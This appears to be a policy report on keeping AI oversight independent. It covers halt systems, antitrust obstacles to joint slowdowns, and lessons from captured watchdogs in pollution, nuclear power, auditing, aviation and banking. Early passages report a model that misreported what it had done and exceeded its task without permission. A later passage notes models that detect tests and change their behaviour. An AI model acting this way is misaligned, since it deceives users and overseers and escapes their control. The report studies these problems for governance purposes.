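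OpenAI has since built a halt system called Control Room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before it generates any output. Once someone orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses its requests, and the job stops making progress within 35 seconds. This doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to shut down, which matters if the model inside it is the problem. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so the system doesn't prevent the kind of delay that occurred in September, when people hesitated to give it.

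On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at describing truthfully what it had done, and that it sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user's permission. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the earlier model on two safety evaluations, and that OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference. The timing suggests that OpenAI was not concerned only with appearances.

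These decisions are the best evidence that a leading developer will accept a commercial disadvantage for the sake of caution under competition, but each also served OpenAI's commercial interests to some extent. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and no company wants its models to break into another firm again. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that endangers only strangers, for instance by making it easier to design a pathogen.

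A pause will also set a company back further if research speeds up. At twice the old rate of progress, an 11-day pause loses as much progress as a 22-day pause used to. Monitoring may be harder to sustain than either pause because it never ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a rival that skipped it could do about 20% more work with the same machines. A company trying to catch up could check fewer jobs, and outsiders would be much less likely to notice that than a cancelled pause.

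### Slowing down together

If nobody wants to stop alone, the obvious answer is to stop together. In February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, Anthropic's leaders urged developers to build new models more slowly, and Sam Altman backed the idea. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had already asked the US government to support the tools for slowing development.

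American competition law is an obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to make less of something, or to make it later, is a textbook example. Rivals may pause at the same time if each decides independently, and they may lobby the government together. But if they promise one another to hold back their models, customers can sue, arguing that a cartel denied them better products, and collect three times their losses if they win.

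Chatbot subscribers made a version of this argument in court on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

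The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. Executives may say similar things because they see similar dangers, and Anthropic carried on in August when OpenAI paused. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may tell its safety staff to stop talking to their counterparts at other companies.

Developers who agree to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making an argument similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and left such arguments to Congress.

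There are reasons to keep antitrust law strict. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Competitors who discuss the pace of a technology can agree to delay its safety features as easily as its dangerous ones. They could also use a joint pause to preserve their lead over smaller companies, which is the capture that David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking.

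A waiver could guard against this by covering only named safety measures, requiring officials to attend the meetings and keep a record, banning any talk of prices or customers, and expiring on a fixed date. A statute that ordered every covered developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also penalize developers that didn't stop, which would make stopping worthwhile. But it couldn't bind a developer in China, which would require an agreement between governments and ways to verify it.

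### What war and emergencies do to the channels

National rivalry makes the incentive problem worse, because the government that could order a stop also wants to win. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it wrote that policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that Washington had made little progress on safety. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was pressing the company that same week to accept new terms for military use. The possible consequences of refusing included measures under the Defense Production Act.

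That act is an example of how long emergency powers can last. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, to let presidents put government orders ahead of private ones. Congress has renewed it many times, and the threat to Anthropic came about 75 years later. The act could also help with a joint slowdown, because it protects companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement for national defence. Officials used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic. An administration could try to use the provision for safety talks between developers, but would have to show that slowing down served national defence.

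Other emergency powers have been just as hard to end. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four presidential declarations of emergency were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and made new ones lapse unless the president renewed them every year. Presidents have found renewal easy. More than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, they were still renewing it.

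Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

Wars have sometimes strengthened oversight as well. In 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to examine military contracts, and it kept working throughout the Second World War. In 1943 it exposed a Wright Aeronautical factory in Ohio that had sold defective aircraft engines after military inspectors approved them. The inspectors had failed under pressure to produce more engines, but the committee, a separate body with its own staff and the power to demand documents, caught the failure. The war also gave senators a strong reason to care, because bad engines killed American pilots.

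AI could align interests in a similar way, since a commander needs models that follow orders. An accident gives officials a reason to look inside developers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in outside investigators and signed the September accord. A close military rival gives officials a reason to want the model sooner and to classify what they learn about it. The danger is greatest when both happen at once, because an agency might then find a serious flaw in a model the army already uses and have to decide whether to tell anyone.

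Expiry dates can limit the damage if the power ends when no one acts. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress expanded the FBI's power to demand business records and set the expansion to expire in December 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and officials secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A leak revealed the practice in 2013, and Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015. The expanded power lapsed in March 2020, when lawmakers and the president couldn't agree on another extension. That was more than 14 years after the first deadline, but the 1979 emergency, which a president can renew alone, shows no sign of ending.

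## What kept watchdogs independent in other dangerous industries?

Officials have redesigned failed watchdogs in pollution control, nuclear power, accounting, aviation and banking, and the results give some idea of which redesigns work. Researchers tested the redesign with a randomised experiment only in pollution control.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, is one of the country's fastest-growing and most polluted industrial states. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to send an annual audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and wrote a report. The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row, and the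 board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

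The researchers worked with the board to change the system for some of the 473 plants that needed audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement in 2009 and 2010. For the rest, they made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
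- **Spot checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the spot checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, were within the legal limit. Independent checks found that 59% were above the limit. The auditors' false readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

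| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and checkers in the share of all pollutant readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more willing to report a violation at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms.

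Spot checks can deter lying even when most readings go unchecked. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20% chance of being checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A plant would have to offer a larger bribe to make up for that risk.

Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, gives this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The cuts came mostly from water pollutants and the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limit. It cut off a plant's utilities or threatened closure in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less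 than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour only where the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the reduction roughly in half. Better auditors also can't help when a plant files no audit, and about 30% of plants in the new system filed none, much as under the old one.

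The researchers introduced the four changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without spot checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor to lie, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the experiment lasted only two years and that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

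The regulator kept the reform, and since March 2015 software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither officials nor companies can choose them. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate the reports have been since then. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But those rules also include audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can again commission the audits regulators rely on, the old conflict of interest will return.

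### Separating the nuclear regulator from the promoter

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics in the 1960s complained that the commission's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975.

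Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the new agency had kept many of its predecessor's attitudes. One NRC commissioner called the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Industry opposition had delayed a requirement for instruments that would have helped operators understand an accident. Shortly before the meltdown, the reactor's main inspector had completed an inspection by reading company records and talking to staff, without examining any equipment. The President's Commission concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not provide an acceptable level of safety.

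In the 1974 law, Congress required GAO, its audit office, to review the new regulator within five years. GAO found that the commissioners needed measurable goals and a chairman with real executive authority.

After the accident, the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and the small failures that can lead to large ones. It created a separate enforcement office, and it typically keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since. The regulator may not deserve the credit, because the industry had its own reasons to fear another meltdown and set up its own safety group. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a campaign group that investigates government, cited inspectors who said the agency had discouraged them from finding violations.

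The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). It now faces greater pressure, partly because of AI. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear power, in part to supply data centres. His May 2025 executive order gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and limits the fees it can recover if it misses deadlines, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC is also merging its licensing and inspection teams, which puts inspectors in the same units as colleagues with deadlines to meet.

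In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had spoken out for the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that an Energy Department lawyer told a meeting that summer to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". The NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) describes a proposal to cut inspection hours by 40% but spare the resident inspectors.

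*'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies the agency will rubber-stamp anything and argues that regulators must act faster because demand for power is soaring. Supporters of the changes say the NRC had been "frozen in time". The country has completed only three reactors in 25 years, though some experts blame construction costs. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September supports a more efficient NRC, but questions whether the agency has assessed the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents.

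The 1974 law separated the regulator from the officials who promoted the industry, but the president still appoints the regulator's leaders. When the president is the industry's main promoter, this separation protects the regulator much less.

### Auditors after Enron

In the year before its collapse in December 2001, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts therefore put $52 million at risk. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to choose the auditor, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. A compulsory levy, paid mainly by listed companies, funds the board, so no audit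 firm can threaten its budget.

In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of the board's inspections on foreign auditors with clients on American stock exchanges. He compared auditors the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments had refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and to warn that a client might fail. Countries that exclude inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

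Congress left the central conflict of interest in place, since companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

An inspector must also keep its plans secret. Senior staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, learned through leaks from the oversight board which audits the inspectors planned to examine, and they improved the paperwork beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on staff exams. In Gujarat, the spot checks worked partly because nobody knew where the next one would be.

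The board's members can't rely on job security either. In 2010 the Supreme Court removed one of their protections against dismissal, and in 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chairman.

### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner itself, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees and deal with them directly. From 2005 its rules allowed a manufacturer to run an in-house unit and select its members, which put company managers between them and the FAA.

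Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development without key FAA officials knowing. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. The manuals left MCAS out. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

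The in-house inspectors exercised government authority while Boeing controlled their careers, and they were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A law passed in December 2020 lets the FAA approve individual members of these units and forbids managers to interfere with their work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The fault was in manufacturing, so it doesn't show that the certification reform failed. But the FAA's head admitted that the agency's oversight of the factory had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on paperwork.

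The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factory and held production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. The limit cost Boeing far more than a typical fine and gave it a reason to fix the factory quickly. The FAA still had the power to limit production and was willing to use it, though only after 346 deaths and a near miss.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

American regulators keep teams of examiners working inside the largest banks all year. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners. A critic quoted by Global Security Mag points out, however, that banks get larger, rotating teams and that bank examiners have decades of practice to draw on.

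Being close to a bank helps examiners understand it, but can make them reluctant to confront it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim's 2009 report described staff who were afraid to speak up and too deferential to the banks.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months, citing her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

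She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In excerpts that journalists published in 2014, a supervisor called one of Goldman's deals "legal but shady", and his team then raised it only gently with the bank. The recordings come from one aggrieved employee at one bank, but they fit what Beim had described five years earlier, before she arrived.

Regulators respond to this risk partly by moving examiners between banks after a few years. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, shows why it helps to have different people examine the same bank. State and federal officials take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. The federal officials downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state officials, and where state officials were more lenient, banks failed more often. The researchers attributed much of the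 leniency to concern for the local economy and found no sign that officials were seeking jobs at the banks.

### The revolving door

Studies in fields other than AI have found both harm and benefit from the revolving door, though many people, including Birhane and colleagues, treat it as a form of capture.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these extra patents were of lower quality. In a 2012 study of lobbying, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for their connections as well as their knowledge.

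In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on cases about misleading accounts. They found that the agency's enforcement was generally tougher when its lawyers went on to firms that defend companies against it, perhaps because winning hard cases makes a lawyer more valuable to those firms. They found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

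These results are compatible if the effect depends on why a firm would hire the official. A lawyer who wants to be hired for skill, which many firms may value, benefits from a reputation for toughness. An examiner who wants a job at one particular company benefits from pleasing it. A rule that keeps officials from joining a firm they have recently examined addresses the patent office's problem without making it hard to recruit people who might later want to work in the industry. It would not stop leaks. In 2015 Goldman paid New York State $50 million after an employee who had previously worked at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a friend still at the Fed.

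### Where the comparison breaks down

Paying for accuracy only makes sense if somebody can measure it, and harm was easier to measure in Gujarat than it is in AI. A checker could take a second reading at the same chimney and compare the two numbers. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so a disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is lying or wrong.

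These industries also change slowly. American nuclear plants are about 42 years old on average, so an inspector can learn how one works and use that knowledge for a whole career. AI developers replace their models within months. Reforms commonly take three years to pass and two more to evaluate, and by then developers would have withdrawn the models those reforms were meant to cover.

Randomly assigning auditors requires many companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an audit firm could survive losing any one client. AI has only a few leading developers and few evaluators able to examine them. Boeing is a closer comparison because it is the only US maker of large airliners, so the FAA can't treat it as replaceable.

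The choice of cases may also mislead, because it includes only watchdogs that failed and then changed. Any that stayed independent from the start might be more informative.

Most of the repairs followed a disaster that was terrible but left the public able to respond. Enron's shareholders lost their money, and two crashes grounded the MAX for well over a year. The exception is Gujarat, whose regulator approached the researchers in 2009 without waiting for a catastrophe, because it already knew its audits were unreliable.

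## Which safeguards would resist capture, and what could defeat them?

The obvious way to protect oversight is to add more channels, so that a warning lost in one can get through another. As a hypothetical example, if three channels each fail 30% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Suppose instead that a single cause closes all three channels at once 6% of the time, and that each also fails for reasons of its own 24% of the time. Each channel is about as unreliable as before, and roughly a fifth of its failures come from the shared cause. But all three now fail together about 7.3% of the time. Adding a fourth channel lowers this only to about 6.3%, and no number of channels could bring it below 6%. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would do more, lowering the rate for three channels to 4.3%.

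Engineers have used a version of this calculation since 1975, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. One industrial safety standard assumes that 1% to 10% of a sensor's failures have a cause shared with other sensors. Nobody has measured the figure for watchdogs. It is probably higher, because sensors have no opponent looking for a way to disable them all at once. But the calculation assumes that a shared cause closes every channel, and few causes do. For example, a president can replace a federal regulator but not California's attorney general.

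Engineers look for whatever the parts have in common, such as the same software or maintenance staff, and then separate or vary it. In AI oversight the likeliest candidates are these:

- **One funder.** If the same company or donor pays for an evaluator, a university laboratory and a campaign group, all three may go quiet on the same subject.
- **One source of information.** A board, an evaluator and a regulator may all rely on the developer's own records, so one falsified file could mislead all of them.
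- **One appointing power.** On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), this overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Congress could now create three commissions to watch AI, and one president could replace the leaders of all three.

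### When extra watchdogs make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's reasons, which go beyond shared causes of failure. People check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and take more risks when they feel protected. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in the way of their work, for example by propping locked doors open.

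Carelessness alone would have to be severe to make three oversight channels worse than one. If a lone channel fails 30% of the time, three independent ones do worse only when each fails more than about 67% of the time. Overconfidence is the more realistic danger in AI. A developer that expects evaluators to catch its mistakes may test less and submit more dangerous models, which can cancel the benefit of the extra channels even if every evaluator works as hard as before.

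The evidence for these effects is thin. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that interviews with guards and others gave some sign of them at American plants, but that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The practical advice that follows is to give each evaluator a question nobody else is responsible for answering, and to have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the work without warning.

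### Dividing the work

Dividing a regulator's job may resist capture better than duplicating it. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed mathematically that a government can guard against capture by splitting tasks among several regulators, even if none of them is especially public-spirited. Each regulator sees only its own part of what the company wants to hide, so it doesn't know how much its silence is worth. It may ask for too large a bribe and lose the deal, whereas a single regulator who knew everything could ask for the right amount.

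Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, studied a different division, between the official who inspects a company before an accident and the one who investigates afterwards. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If a payment twice as large is four times as hard to hide, for example, an agency that does both jobs can halve the difficulty by taking a $2 million bribe as two payments of $1 million. An inspector who hands over to someone else after an accident can't spread the payments this way, and the investigator may discover the bribe.

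Canada's transport department used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and investigate crashes, until the government created a separate board for investigations. The equivalent for AI would be an accident investigator independent of whoever approved the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI negotiated the terms on which outsiders examined its agents.

These results come from models, and dividing oversight among regulators has costs. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that two regulators produce a less efficient outcome than one, at least in the short run. Hiriart and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several corrupt officials, each demanding a separate bribe, extract more than a single official would.

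### Eight safeguards

The table compares eight safeguards that bear on the kinds of capture and pressure seen in 2025 and 2026.

| Safeguard | Attack it guards against | How an opponent could defeat it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding and assigned evaluators | Choosing or paying for a lenient examiner | Lobbying to get the choice back | A levy, and some poor matches | Strong in other fields, none in AI |
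| Protected right to publish | Vetoes and heavy redaction | Withholding evidence earlier | Leaked trade secrets | A few cases |
| Cooling-off periods | The promise of a later job | Rewards through third parties | Harder recruitment | Mixed |
| Expertise inside government | Reliance on the company's account | Cutting the budget or hiring the staff away | High salaries | Promising, mainly from Britain |
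| Written triggers | Pressure when the decision comes | Gaming the measurement or rewriting the rule | False alarms | Almost none in AI |
| Overlapping authorities | Capture of one government | Preemption | Conflicting rules | Moderate |
| Court review | Arbitrary or vindictive orders | Secrecy and delay | Time | Mixed |
| International verification | A rival that keeps racing | Hidden chips and better algorithms | Intrusive inspections and lost benefits | Untested in AI |

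### Who pays and who chooses

Italy has assigned auditors on a larger scale than Gujarat did. Professional auditors must review every Italian town's budget, and mayors used to choose them. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government decided to assign these auditors at random. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors could not influence the date. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so.

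Before the reform introduced random assignment, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% had been reappointed by the mayor. Afterwards both figures were about 1% or less. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and raised their net surplus by 8%, mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax without raising rates. The gains were larger in towns that had shown more signs of capture. Nearby towns still waiting for the reform improved about 60% as much, presumably because their mayors expected closer scrutiny.

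In small towns the improvement came largely from auditors who were new to the system. An AI fund should therefore help new evaluators to form instead of drawing lots among the few that exist. This would also help with the main practical obstacle, which is that a lottery would have only three or four organisations to draw from, some with business ties to the developer.

Funding the reform would be easier than keeping it in place. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. But in December 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees while bargaining with the government over budget measures. They didn't have to corrupt any auditor because they could lobby to change the rule. AI developers are far richer than these municipalities and would have more to gain from such lobbying.

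### The right to publish

A company that can veto a report or remove its important findings doesn't need to influence the evaluator who wrote it. The remedy is to give evaluators a legal right to publish, with exceptions only for defined categories such as customer data, and to have a neutral reviewer settle disputes about redactions. Evaluators should also send the full report to a public agency, as the FRONTIER Act would require of its verifiers.

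A company could get around an evaluator's right to publish by limiting what the evaluator sees or by not inviting it back, so developers also need a duty to give access. Officials could also block publication by classifying the findings. The main drawback of the right is the risk to trade secrets. The evidence for it is encouraging but limited, and comes mainly from METR's experience with Anthropic.

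Publication also can't correct a finding that was wrong from the start. Rost argues that openness works well when the obstacle is a trade secret, as with the sentencing program COMPAS, but not when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Even full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve that problem.

### Jobs and expertise

A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they have recently overseen. Suppose a job at an AI developer would pay an official an extra $1 million a year for five years. A one-year ban removes only a fifth of that gain, but it makes any promise of the job harder to trust, because nobody can enforce an informal offer a year later, when the official no longer has any power over the company. A developer can evade the ban by steering the official to a law firm, an investor or a trade group.

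Banning officials from later jobs anywhere in the AI industry, not just at companies they had examined, would make recruitment harder, and it is already difficult. Bullock (2026) notes that Meta has offered some researchers packages worth at least $1 billion. That is at least 100 years of funding for the US government's AI testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year.

Officials who can test a model themselves don't have to accept a company's description of it. Winter and Bullock suggest new hiring powers and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Many reservists would work for developers, though, so they would need to stay out of decisions about their employers. The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 showed that government testers can find serious faults, but also that they need the right to inspect the fix.

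Expertise doesn't fully protect officials from adopting an industry's outlook. Wei and colleagues suggested possible remedies for most kinds of industry influence, but for the effects of shared identity, social networks and status, they wrote only that more research was needed.

### Triggers written in advance

A trigger is a rule that applies automatically when something measurable happens. People argue over it before anyone knows which company will lose. Anyone who later wants to ignore the danger has to break or change the rule in public, instead of just failing to act.

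*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes rules modeled on Basel III, the banking rules written after the 2008 crisis, which make banks hold more capital as their assets become riskier. Each AI model would be scored by multiplying the computing power used to train it by two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how freely it can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. A high score would automatically trigger more independent audits, tighter isolation and slower deployment. Requirements would also tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly and relax when it slowed.

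Suppose a model scores 100 for computing power, 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, which multiply to 8. A developer that rated its autonomy at 0.5 instead could cut the score to 5 without changing the model. Banks lowered their own risk estimates in much the same way. Regulators responded with a floor that keeps a bank's figure from falling below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. The same floor here would keep the model's score from falling below 5.8. The scores would still be untested estimates, and the proposal concedes the danger of "false assurance".

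False alarms are the main drawback of automatic halts. Suppose developers submit 50 model versions a year, one of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The test would raise about 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the halts would be unnecessary. Companies and officials would soon want to weaken the trigger. An automatic two-week hold for outside review would be easier to sustain than an automatic ban.

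A trigger must also stay in force until someone needs it. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no one else had to agree. A trigger in a statute, or in a contract like OpenAI's with California's attorney general, is harder to remove quietly.

### More than one government

If one government neglects its duty or serves a company's interests, another can still act. States have already passed safety laws while Congress had none. According to Winter and Bullock, the fear of a burdensome patchwork of state rules on the most advanced models is "almost purely hypothetical". They think the federal government should eventually take the lead, because few states could store or use sensitive technical reports. But they would let Congress override state laws only in areas where it has already chosen a federal approach. A broad override would be hard to undo, since only 27 bills became law in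 2023.

If several governments can each block a model, they will also block more safe models by mistake. If each of five authorities wrongly blocks a safe model 10% of the time, independently, at least one does so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Overlapping authority is therefore safer for collecting information than for issuing bans. Many authorities could receive incident reports, while a ban might require one of them to act and a court or a second authority to confirm it within days.

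Separate authorities also have to share what they find. Rost found that the use of sentencing programs is resilient because American states make their own decisions, so no single failure can corrupt the whole country. But no body tracks the programs' performance across states, so an error found in one state may go unnoticed in another. Foreign regulators add protection if the US government is captured, though they have little power over models that American companies use only internally.

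### Courts

A judge can make officials explain an order they would rather not explain. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a second ruling on the day of the Slaughter decision. The Court held narrowly that the administration had failed to let a member of the Federal Reserve's board argue her case before dismissing her for cause. The right to a hearing may therefore offer some protection, but an AI regulator shouldn't count on the same treatment as the Federal Reserve.

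Delay is the usual way to defeat a court. The government gains when an order stays in force during a lawsuit, and a company gains when a lawsuit keeps a rule from taking effect. Wei and colleagues call the company's tactic procedural obstruction and list no known remedy for it.

One compromise would let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it after reading the evidence, which could be done in private if the evidence was secret. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so the Commerce Department would have had to justify its letter to someone outside the administration to keep the model offline that long. Judges often defer to officials on national security, so this rule would catch an order with no evidence behind it more reliably than one with weak evidence.

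### Checking a rival country

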